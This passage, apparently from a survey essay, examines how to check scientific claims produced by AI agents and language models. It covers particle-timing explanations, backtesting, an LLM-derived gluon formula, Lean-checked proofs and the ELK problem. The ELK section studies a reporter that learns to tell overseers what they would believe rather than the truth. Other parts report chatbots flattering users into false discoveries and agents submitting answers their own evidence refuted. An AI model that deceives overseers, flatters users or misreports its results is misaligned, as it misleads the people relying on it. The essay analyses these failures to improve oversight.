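In a hypothetical case where muons and electrons have identical timing, each photon has a 1% chance of arriving at 200 nanoseconds and otherwise arrives at a random moment in the first 40. An event with 114 photons then includes a late one 68% of the time, compared with 13% for an event with 14 photons. On average, about 75% of the photons in the larger event arrive in the first quarter of its duration, compared with 37% in the smaller one. The averages would be equal if both events had four photons, which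 is about the number each particle produces at 25 metres in Eulig's simulation.

The three agents could have found the error by applying a fixed 1-nanosecond window to the events they already had, which puts muons ahead by 0.37 to 0.17, but none of them did. They noticed that the difference faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly, so they correctly identified where their method worked, but their explanation of why it worked was wrong.

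### Explanations that the agents' own tables refute

The other four cases, one Claude episode with the misleading prompt and three Gemini episodes, involved the spread of arrival times. All five Claude agents with the misleading prompt rejected the false statement about electrons once they had data. One of them then chose the spread as its main quantity, saying that the muon's track and the angle of its light produce a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early share, claiming that the order of the two particles changed with distance, although muons were ahead at all three distances in its table.

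One Gemini agent argued from the electron's cascade that electrons always have the larger spread, and another argued from the geometry of Cherenkov light that muons do. Each had some data that agreed with its rule and some that did not. Eulig found that most of the muons' spread comes from a few late photons. Removing the latest 5% of photons cuts the spread from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds at 10 metres, but hardly changes the early share.

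### Two tests of an explanation

Eulig proposes a simple regime-shift test for such claims. An examiner uses the agent's explanation to predict which particle should score higher at a distance the agent did not use to justify it, then checks the prediction against data from the simulator, running it once more if necessary. For example, one claim was that electrons always have the larger spread. The agent's data supported this at 10 metres, with 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons, but not at 20 metres, with 9.10 for electrons and 10.25 for muons. Because the prediction fails, a person should review the claim before anyone accepts it.

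The regime-shift test caught the four claims about spread. The three claims about early light needed a different check because those agents had already limited them to short distances. Eulig recalculated the early share with a fixed window on the agents' own events and found that muons had the sharper start. This second check works only if the examiner already knows the right quantity to calculate, so it suits settled physics but not a new theory. The regime-shift test needs only the agent's claim and a trustworthy source of data at the new setting.

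Together the two checks caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed both checks after he had classified the episodes, which weakens the evidence. All seven cases are also wrong explanations, so they do not show how often the checks would flag a correct one.

Noise could easily cause such false alarms. In the fourth claim about spread, a Gemini agent said that muons have the larger spread. Its single run at 25 metres contradicted this, giving 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons, but muons had the larger spread when Eulig pooled all the runs at that distance. He has other reasons to think the agent's explanation was wrong, but the test flagged it because of a chance result. Electrons had the larger spread in 5 of the 26 runs at that distance, so an examiner should collect more events before treating a failed prediction as a refutation.

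The study is also small. It covers one task in one simulator, and Eulig classified every episode himself. He claims that the pattern exists but doesn't estimate how common it is. An agent that finds a sound quantity a third of the time would still have about a 13% chance of failing five times in a row. The Gemini agents also ran in different software from the Claude agents, so any difference between them may not come from the models.

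### Wrong laws that predict well

Eulig points out that his checks can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm one, because a wrong mechanism may predict correctly at every setting anyone tries. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, reports several wrong laws that passed a prediction test. Chauhan gave an agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered laws, and the agent had to work out the law in each. In one world, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r². Chauhan then used the agent's law to predict later motion and motion from a new starting point, and separately compared the law's form with that of the true law.

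In 20 trials with altered laws, 8 answers passed the prediction test and 5 matched the true law, but only 2 did both. Most of the wrong laws that passed came from a world with altered drag, the resistance a body meets in a fluid. The true drag force was proportional to speed to the power 1.6. All five answers for this world passed the prediction test, but only one had the right power. Another agent fitted a power of about 1.54, close to the truth, but reported a force proportional to speed because that was simpler. Its prediction errors were about 2% and 8%, under the 10% limit.

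Drag slows every body down, so different drag laws can produce similar motion, and changing the starting point may do little to distinguish them. A much faster start would have been a better test. If a force proportional to speed equals one proportional to speed to the power 1.6 at some speed, the second is about four times as large at ten times that speed. A regime-shift test is useful only if the rival laws' predictions differ by more than the permitted error under the new conditions.

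The altered gravity gave the reverse result. Four of the five answers had a power close to 2.3, but three of those failed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors in the constants built up over many orbits. Judging by predictions alone would have wrongly rejected them. One agent ruled out Newton's law because the orbit slowly turned, the same kind of evidence that Mercury's orbit provided against it.

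These results are preliminary. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and only two of the completed trials used unaltered laws, so the results cannot yet show whether knowing the familiar laws misleads agents.

### What agents do with evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' reasoning on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight fields. The tasks included running molecular simulations, identifying unknown ions in a solution and working out a hidden electrical circuit. The agents used three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two *scaffolds*, which are programs that pass the model's requests to tools and return the results.

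For a sample of runs, the researchers turned the agent's written record into a diagram linking hypotheses, tests, evidence and conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time in a check of 25 records.

| What happened in the record | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
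| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one record, an agent trying to identify a molecule noted that its candidate should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It concluded that the candidate was wrong, then submitted it as its final answer.

Changing the scaffold made little difference. In a statistical model of what determined success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But both scaffolds were simple, and more elaborate ones, such as several agents that criticise each other, could still help.

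The percentages do not show that the agents' answers were wrong. Agents left evidence unused most often in routine tasks such as running a simulation (82% of records), which were also the tasks they solved most reliably. Some results in such tasks need no comment. The figures also lack a comparison with human scientists doing the same work.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents reach a result cannot justify it. This seems right, but people can still justify the result by testing it directly. The agent's reasoning matters most when the available tests are weak. If an agent ignored contrary evidence, people should initially consider its result less likely to be correct and test it more before relying on it.

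### Testing theories on later papers

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated systems can produce a research paper for as little as $15, but new experiments are slow and expensive. Theories can be checked more cheaply by *backtesting*, in which researchers generate theories from information available up to a certain date, then compare them with results published afterwards.

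Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, backtested theories about AI research. Their system, Theorizer, collects up to 100 papers on a question and extracts the relevant findings. A language model, GPT-4.1, then uses the findings to propose laws and state where they apply. For comparison, the same model proposed laws without the papers. In both conditions, the researchers asked for accurate laws in some runs and novel ones in others.

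Theorizer could use papers up to June 2025, and the team tested the laws on papers from the following six months. A second language model drew about five predictions from each law and judged whether each later paper supported them, contradicted them or did neither.

| Laws requested | Papers supplied | Laws that later papers tested | Average support for tested laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | 51% | 90% |
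| Accurate | No | 45% | 88% |
| Novel | Yes | 16% | 61% |
| Novel | No | 4% | 34% |

Supplying papers hardly changed the support for accurate laws, but raised it from 34% to 61% for novel ones.

Later papers test a law more strongly than known results do, because nobody can adjust the law to fit results that do not exist yet. A language model has been trained on much of the older literature, so its proposed law may agree with that literature only by repeating it.

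But later results often resemble old ones, because researchers repeat familiar experiments with small changes. This may be why laws written from memory did so well when the model aimed for accuracy. A later paper is a regime-shift test only if its conditions are also new. Backtesting also checks a law's predictions but not its explanation. The three agents' early-light result would pass a backtest if every later paper placed the particle 10 metres from the sensor.

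Later papers tested about half of the laws written for accuracy, but a much smaller share of the novel ones. The 34% figure comes from only 34 laws. Multiplying the last two columns of the table suggests that roughly 10% of novel laws written with papers were supported, compared with about 1% of those written without them. An untested law may be wrong, or it may concern something that nobody has tried yet.

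Published papers are also a biased sample, because researchers often do not report failures. Suppose a prediction fails in half of all experiments, and researchers publish every success but only half of the failures. The prediction would then succeed in 67% of published experiments. This bias could inflate all the support figures, but it should have less effect on the comparison between laws written with and without papers.

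The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for the missing tests. GPT-4.1's average estimate of the chance that its novel laws were true was 76% with papers and 67% without, well above the support found for either group.

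## Formulas and proofs produced by language models, 2025–2026

Theorizer's laws about AI research could not be checked until later experiments were done. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists can often check a claim sooner, because it is supposed to follow from premises they already accept. In 2025 and 2026, language models produced a formula for colliding gluons, several hundred mathematical manuscripts, and the central idea of a paper on quantum mechanics.

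### A gluon amplitude that textbooks set to zero

Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks together. To find the probability that gluons scatter in a particular way, physicists calculate a number called an *amplitude*. Its simplest part, called the *tree-level* part, comes from diagrams without closed loops. Each gluon has a *helicity*, which is plus if its spin points along its direction of travel and minus if it points the opposite way.

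According to textbooks, the tree-level amplitude for four or more gluons is zero if exactly one of them has minus helicity. The usual argument is that each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and physicists can choose these vectors so that they are all perpendicular to each other. Each vector must then combine with a momentum, but each diagram contributes at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

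In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this argument. The convenient description involves dividing by a quantity that can be zero. Physicists write a gluon's momentum as the product of two pairs of numbers, called spinors. The division fails when the first spinors of all the gluons are proportional, which they call the *half-collinear* case. The exception does not occur in ordinary spacetime, because the second spinors would then be proportional too, but it is possible in *Klein space*, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. The textbook result therefore still holds for the gluons in a particle collider, and no experiment there can test the new formula.

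The human physicists found this gap and worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand. The expression for six gluons had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro then found much shorter forms for a special case, in which one gluon comes in and the rest go out. From these it guessed a formula for any number of gluons:

A = product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½ × [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

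Here A is the amplitude without some standard factors, gluon 1 is the incoming one, and each s is the sign of a quantity calculated from the second spinors.

The formula can be written in terms of each outgoing gluon's slope, the ratio of the two numbers in its second spinor. If all the outgoing gluons have equal energy, A can be computed from the list of their slopes, in the gluons' order. Each place where the list can be cut in two contributes +1 if the slope just before the cut is larger than the slope just after it and the average slope before the cut is larger than the average of the whole list. It contributes −1 if neither is true and 0 if only one is true. A is the product of these contributions.

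| Slopes of three outgoing gluons | First cut | Second cut | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2, 0, 1.5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2, −0.6 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The expression that the physicists had found by hand for four gluons gives the same three values for these invented examples.

### From six gluons to any number

Agreement for three to six gluons is a small correspondence check, and a wrong formula can pass it. For example, if n is the number of gluons, adding (n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6) to the right formula changes nothing in the four known cases but makes the result wrong by 24 for seven gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro had looked for a pattern in those same four cases, so matching them was weak evidence about larger numbers of gluons.

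The physicists had better tests. Weinberg's soft theorem requires the amplitude for n gluons to become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times a known factor as one gluon's energy goes to zero. The new formula meets this requirement because, when the last gluon's energy goes to zero, the last factor in the product is the known factor and the others form the formula for n − 1 gluons. The physicists also confirmed that the formula satisfies known relations between amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. These tests cover any number of gluons, but the soft theorem test would not reveal an error that disappears whenever any gluon's energy goes to zero.

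The full test was the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds the amplitude for n gluons from the amplitudes for smaller groups and is equivalent to adding up every diagram. An internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and produced a proof. In outline, the proof shows that one type of term is always zero in the special case. Nearly every piece of the recursion contains such a term, so only one piece is left, and rewriting it gives the formula.

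Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the group then spent a week taking the solution apart, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Few other people could have done this. jakubkrys, who did a PhD on this kind of amplitude, writes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that he found the proof just about understandable with serious effort, but could not fully follow the step in which the terms vanish. He says he understands about 90% of the gluon paper, but only about 30% of a follow-up in which a model extended the result to gravitons with apparently little human guidance. If models keep moving into harder subjects, even fewer people may be able to check their proofs by reading them.

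### A standard method that would have given zero

An examiner could easily have rejected the formula by mistake. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, explain why the nonzero part is so easy to miss. Amplitudes contain fractions such as 1/s, where s depends on the momenta. A careful calculation adds a tiny imaginary quantity iε to the denominator, which gives

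1/(s + iε) = 1/s − iπδ(s)

The first term on the right is an ordinary fraction, with a standard rule for handling s = 0. The second is an infinitely narrow spike at s = 0. Physicists usually leave out iε, which removes the spike but is harmless for most momenta. But for the single-minus amplitudes, the ordinary part is zero and only spikes are left.

BCFW, another popular recursion, leaves out the iε term from the start. Anyone who used it to check the new formula would have found zero, and repeating the check would have given zero again. Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert similarly agreed on a wrong result for the Moon's motion because their calculations left out the same terms.

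The work of Brandhuber and colleagues is not a fully independent check of the gluon amplitudes, because they started from those amplitudes instead of deriving them again. They showed that a version of the amplitudes in a related theory obeys dual superconformal symmetry, a hidden symmetry of other amplitudes in that theory. This is some extra evidence for the gluon result, because nobody had built it to have this property. They also did most of their calculations with Claude Opus 4.6, and state that physicists confirmed all of them.

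The two groups seem to disagree about complex momenta. Guevara and colleagues believe the nonzero amplitudes exist there too, while Brandhuber and colleagues hold that the textbook zero is literally true for complex momenta and that the spikes appear only for real ones. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still derives the textbook zero and mentions the half-collinear case as an exception.

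Alex Lupsasca, an OpenAI employee and co-author of the gluon paper, told the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by AI. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, credits the model with the formula and people with knowing where to look, an idea it traces to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. That division of credit seems fair, and it helps explain why the checking went well. The physicists had set the question and derived the recursion before the model guessed the formula, so they already knew what conditions a correct answer had to satisfy.

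### Hsu's condition for nonlinear quantum mechanics

Checking is harder when the idea for the calculation also comes from the model. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics in *Physics Letters B* and credited its central idea to GPT-5. In standard quantum mechanics, the law for how a state changes is *linear*, meaning that a combination of two states evolves into the same combination of what each would become on its own. Some physicists have considered nonlinear laws, and one question is whether these can be consistent with relativity.

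In relativity, observers can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, so a calculation should give the same final state whether it moves time forward first at place A or first at place B. Hsu's paper works out what this condition requires when the law depends on the state.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the criterion tests for something other than linearity. An invented example shows how this can happen when a test checks whether the order of two steps matters. Let a be a number at place A and b a number at place B, both starting at 1. A step at A replaces a with a + b, and a step at B doubles b. Taking the step at A first gives a = 2 and b = 2, while starting with B gives a = 3 and b = 2. The order matters, although both steps are linear. If each step instead squares its own number, the steps are nonlinear but their order doesn't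 matter. The test therefore detects whether a step at one place depends on the other place, which in this example is unrelated to linearity.

Hsu defended the paper. Its criterion is reasonable if used only to judge whether a particular nonlinear law fits with relativity, because a law that fails the test does not. Quantum mechanics also differs from the example with two numbers because distant particles can share one state, so a law that depends on the state may involve both places even when it appears to concern only one. But the test does not show that nonlinearity caused a failure, or that a law that passes is acceptable in other ways. The seriousness of Oppenheim's objection depends on which of these conclusions someone draws from the test.

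A referee or a second language model could confirm that the condition follows from its assumptions by repeating the algebra. Oppenheim's objection would stand even if every line of the derivation were correct, so somebody also has to compare the condition with the question it is meant to answer.

### False breakthroughs with chatbots

Guevara's group and Hsu had the expertise to judge much of what the models gave them, but many chatbot users do not. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) describes a growing number of people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a chatbot's help. Typically, they have published nothing in the field, and the chatbot has told them over a long conversation that the breakthrough is real. The supposed discovery is often in physics, mathematics or the study of consciousness, and combines ideas from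 several fields under newly invented names.

The post proposes three tests:

1. Give a written account of the idea to a different leading model, with memory and personalisation switched off and without saying whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much the answer will count.
2. State a specific hypothesis that predicts a number, publish the prediction before running an experiment, then run it.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, with the results of the first two tests, and ask other people for criticism.

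The first test takes little effort and probably catches many cases, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same text and so make the same mistakes. eggsyntax warns users not to take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss it. eggsyntax also accepts that an idea can pass the first two tests and still be wrong.

A commenter objected to the second test because scientists can do good work without a new experiment, for instance by explaining existing results or finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled would use any such exception as an excuse. Both are right about the readers they have in mind. The gluon formula would fail the second test because no collider can produce the half-collinear case, but rejecting it for that reason would be a mistake, since the physicists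 had a recursion to check it against. The post already exempts pure mathematics. A better version of the test might require a prediction or else a calculation that other people already trust, and most of the false breakthroughs have neither.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Mathematicians can now check some proofs without relying on anyone's reading of them, and in October 2026 OpenAI released enough proofs to put this ability to serious use. The company had said in September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite.

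On 6 October OpenAI published 722 further manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a large swarm of agents had worked on Navier–Stokes, reportedly at a cost of millions of dollars, while a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all of the later results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

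Some of the claims are about famous questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. A third claim is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, certain zeros of the zeta function all have real part exactly 1/2. The model's result would rule out any with real part above 7/8.

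Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that no outside mathematicians had confirmed the results as a whole at the time of the release. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, but the panel did not endorse the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and summaries of some of the reasoning, but did not name the model or publish the prompts.

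The first corrections came within a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone found a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because specialists need months or years to read major proofs and could find only the most accessible mistakes in one day. Since one error led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts, the number of manuscripts also overstates the number of independent results.

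### What a checked proof guarantees

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to Techno-Science. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a program can check every step.

Lean's checker confirms that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. This doesn't require understanding why the proof works, so Lean can check a million-line proof that no person could follow in the same way as a ten-line one. As in an interactive proof, the checker can be far weaker than whoever found the answer.

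Checking proofs in Lean nearly removes the problem of selection, because a wrong proof fails however many times a model tries, barring bugs in Lean itself. OpenAI chose what to publish from about 4,000 attempted problems, but this matters only for the 58% of results without a formal proof. Human readers must judge those results, and a wrong proof can convince them. OpenAI says that some of them may contain errors.

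But Lean proves the statement that someone typed, and it can't tell whether this is the statement they meant. The Navier–Stokes equations give a good example of how the two can differ. For a fluid of density 1 with no outside force, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. Suppose someone wants to prove that a smooth flow can become infinitely fast, and asks Lean only for a solution that starts smooth and later does so. Now imagine a fluid that fills all of space and moves in the x direction at the same speed everywhere, with

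speed = 1/(1 − t), p = −x/(1 − t)²

The second and third terms of the equation are zero because the speed does not vary from place to place. The acceleration is 1/(1 − t)², which the pressure supplies. The speed starts at 1 and becomes infinite at t = 1. A student could prove this in Lean, but it would not answer the question mathematicians have in mind. An endless volume of moving fluid has infinite energy from the start, and the official problem rules such flows out. If the formal statement left out the finite-energy requirement, Lean would accept a trivial proof of what looked like a famous theorem.

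Even a faithful statement needs careful reading. The Clay Institute will award its Navier–Stokes prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that flows stay smooth, and they assume that no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two say that smoothness can break down, and they let the mathematician choose a force. A proof of one of these last two could win the prize and still leave open whether smoothness can break down without an outside force. Someone who hears only that a model "solved Navier–Stokes" would not know which statement it had proved.

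A formal statement can also be wrong because of its definitions or assumptions. Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, to avoid treating division by zero separately. This is harmless for people who expect it, but it can make a formula true in cases where its author thought the formula had no meaning. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, even a false one, and Lean will accept the proof.

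People therefore still have to read the statement and every definition it uses, but Lean can check the proof, which usually leaves them much less to read. Mathematicians can accept a certified proof that nobody understands, but it is useful to them only if they can interpret the statement. They must also judge whether the result is new and important, because Lean checks neither.

### Premises about the world

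Lean can't certify an empirical theory from observations alone. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) explain in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that Lean works from assumptions to conclusions, whereas scientists mostly want to work from observations to a theory that explains them. No amount of data makes this a deduction, because other theories could always account for the same data. A proof is possible only with added assumptions about the world, such as how measurement errors are distributed.

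Their example is a box of 50 balls from which someone has drawn ten black ones. Across similar boxes, the fraction of black balls averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the next ball is black also depends on how the fraction is distributed across boxes. If it varies smoothly, following a standard distribution called the beta-binomial, the chance is about 82%. But the average and standard deviation could be the same if 14% of boxes were entirely black and the others held 35 or 36 black balls, in suitable proportions. Ten black balls in a row would then be strong evidence that this box is entirely black, and the chance that the next ball is black would rise to about 96%. Lean would certify both calculations, so someone would have to open more boxes to choose between them.

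Medvedev and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent proposes assumptions, a human scientist approves or rejects them, and Lean checks everything the agent derives from them. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on four tasks: the box of balls, the fish population of a simulated lake, the best moment to add salt to water on a stove, and the cooling of a cup of coffee. Both agents gave correct answers with accepted proofs on all four. The scientist had to read 16 to 97 lines per solution, while the complete proofs were 115 to 428 lines long.

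The amount of human work varied a lot. For the lake, Claude submitted work to Lean 43 times and to the scientist six times, while GPT-6.1 Sol submitted work twice to each. The lake required the most assumptions, about which species live there, how numerous they are and how likely a survey is to find them. These problems are small, and experts can easily recognise a strange assumption in them. The results show that the division of labour is workable, but not how often a scientist would notice a bad assumption in an unfamiliar subject, where a correct assumption might look just as strange.

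The same limit applies to OpenAI's claim about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. If the equations do allow infinite speeds, they would stop describing water before that point, so there would be no reason to expect such speeds in a river. Engineers trust the equations because they have compared them with flows in pipes and around ships, and a theorem about the equations could not have replaced those measurements.

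Certified derivations would still make such comparisons more informative. Clairaut could not have certified his result for the Moon in a program like Lean, because he would have had to prove that the terms he left out were small, and they were not. If a prediction has a certified derivation and a faithful statement but disagrees with a sound measurement, at least one of the premises is false. Lean cannot identify which one, so physicists would have to find an experiment that tests the premises separately.

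## A learner trained to agree with its checkers

Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so a learner cannot get a wrong proof accepted by making it persuasive. People are less reliable checkers. If they reward a learner for answers that look right, it may learn to give such answers even when they are false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, explores this problem with a thought experiment about guarding a diamond.

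### Two ways to report on a diamond

An AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its *predictor*, a neural network, predicts what a camera will show next from the camera's recent pictures and a possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence that should leave the diamond in view. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake even though the predicted pictures look perfect.

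To predict those pictures correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second network, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also be right in cases they cannot follow. Vafa and colleagues similarly fine-tuned an orbit network to give forces, but they could calculate every true force.

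Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's description into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the pictures and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

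| What happens | Translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable answers only for the first two rows, where the reporters agree. Adding more such cases leaves the likelihood ratio between the two reporters at 1. If people get a training answer wrong, training favours the simulator, because the simulator copies their mistake.

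A reporter can also match the training answers by accident. Suppose the predictor has a million internal yes-or-no values that have nothing to do with the diamond, each equally likely to be yes or no on any question. On average, about one of them will agree with the right answers to 20 training questions. More questions would remove that coincidence, but they would not distinguish the translator from the simulator.

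People could try to collect better answers by having one person secretly plan a theft and label the result. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker. But a reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick people know would pass this test and still miss a trick based on undiscovered physics. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this could take far more computing power than training the predictor did. For example, predicting how a protein folds may take much less computing power than explaining it.

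### Penalties and their counterexamples

Another approach is to choose between reporters by how they work inside. Training would then minimise

errors on the training answers + c × penalty

where c sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues looked for a suitable penalty by playing a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a possible predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible counterexample defeats the method.

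They first considered a penalty on complexity. This could favor the translator, which needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, over the simulator, which needs a full model of how people reason. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits to describe. The penalty would favor the translator if its dictionary took 1 million bits. But if a larger predictor describes the room atom by atom and the dictionary takes 100 million bits, the penalty would favor the simulator.

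A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to reason from the pictures. But in a predictor with ten trillion variables, even reading off an answer could be slow, and reasoning like a person might be faster. Harder training questions would help only if the translator could answer them and the simulator could not, and both might fail on a question about an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever set of questions could avoid the problem.

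A variation penalises reporters that use the last things the predictor computes. The simulator needs the finished pictures, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. But a thief might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is will finish before the translator, and its answer will be wrong if the theft goes ahead.

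People could also compare answers across cases. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, except that a fake screen in front of the camera tears in one and holds in the other. A simulator would report only the theft with the torn screen, which would look suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever comparisons people make. The work this takes depends mostly on people's checks rather than the predictor's size, so with a large enough predictor it may take less work than translating. Christiano and colleagues thought this argument was far from conclusive.

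Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, rewarding reporters for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state. A reporter can earn that reward by using the numbers in that state to pick at random among events that would fit the pictures.

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but they are weak evidence about whether it would fail on any particular network people actually build, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case. They chose this aim, which is sensible for safety, because a method that works on present systems might break as systems become more capable, perhaps with little warning.

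In 2021 Christiano gave roughly even odds that the worst-case problem can be solved, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. As of October 2026 there appears to be no accepted solution. Researchers also study an easier question, whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher without copying its mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a score for this, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 81% when it could have reached 90%, the score is 0.7.

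A perfect simulator of the teacher would score 0, so a high score is encouraging. But a student may avoid its teacher's errors because they are random and hard to copy. Errors about the fake diamond would follow a pattern, since people would believe the pictures every time. Calculating the score also requires the true answers, so researchers cannot do it for questions nobody can answer.

### Would a learner built on quantum fields have human concepts?

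A translator can work only if the predictor's description contains the diamond in some usable form. Wentworth imagined an extreme case in an online discussion of how his views on AI differ from those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the short story about the falling apple. In this case, a learner represents everything as quantum fields and could predict what people say from the physics of their bodies. Wentworth asked why such a learner would use human concepts when its own predict better.

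One reader thought this might not matter, because a learner that can predict how people would answer any question about what counts as a company can act as though it understood the word. Wentworth replied that people also want to give the learner goals, such as improving a company in ways they would accept. The learner would represent the goal in its own terms, and its versions of "company" and "accept" might match the human ones throughout training but differ in other situations.

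Another commenter explained how that could happen. Suppose people train the learner to predict what a philosopher says about ethics. It could model the philosopher's beliefs, or it could track the sound waves in one part of a room. Both methods give the same answers while the philosopher is there. After the philosopher leaves, the sound waves no longer have anything to do with ethics, but a learner that tracked them would keep calculating the same quantity and might act on it.

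A critic with experience in machine learning found this far-fetched. To predict text from quantum fields, the learner would have to extract people's words from the fields repeatedly, so training would test that skill thoroughly. Engineers also hold back some data to test models on new cases. A model that relied on one room would do badly on later data, and the company selling it would have good reason to fix it. The critic thought the example depended on the learner being almost omniscient, a separate assumption from its having unfamiliar concepts. The other commenter replied that once people put the learner to use, there may be nobody to supply correct answers.

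The critic is right about the room, because people can easily run a regime-shift test there by moving the philosopher and seeing whether the predictions still hold. That test would not help with a theft that nobody can detect. People also write the answers for the held-out data, so those answers would contain the same mistakes. The objection about missing answers is therefore strongest where human judgement fails, even if a person is always present.

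Such a mismatch is less likely if different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, a claim Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The networks that predicted pendulums and orbits give mixed evidence for it, because the concepts they learned depended heavily on how researchers set up the training. Christiano and colleagues doubted that a neat mismatch, such as fields in place of solid objects, would occur in practice. They worried more about networks whose workings do not divide into recognisable concepts.

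### Debate between AI systems

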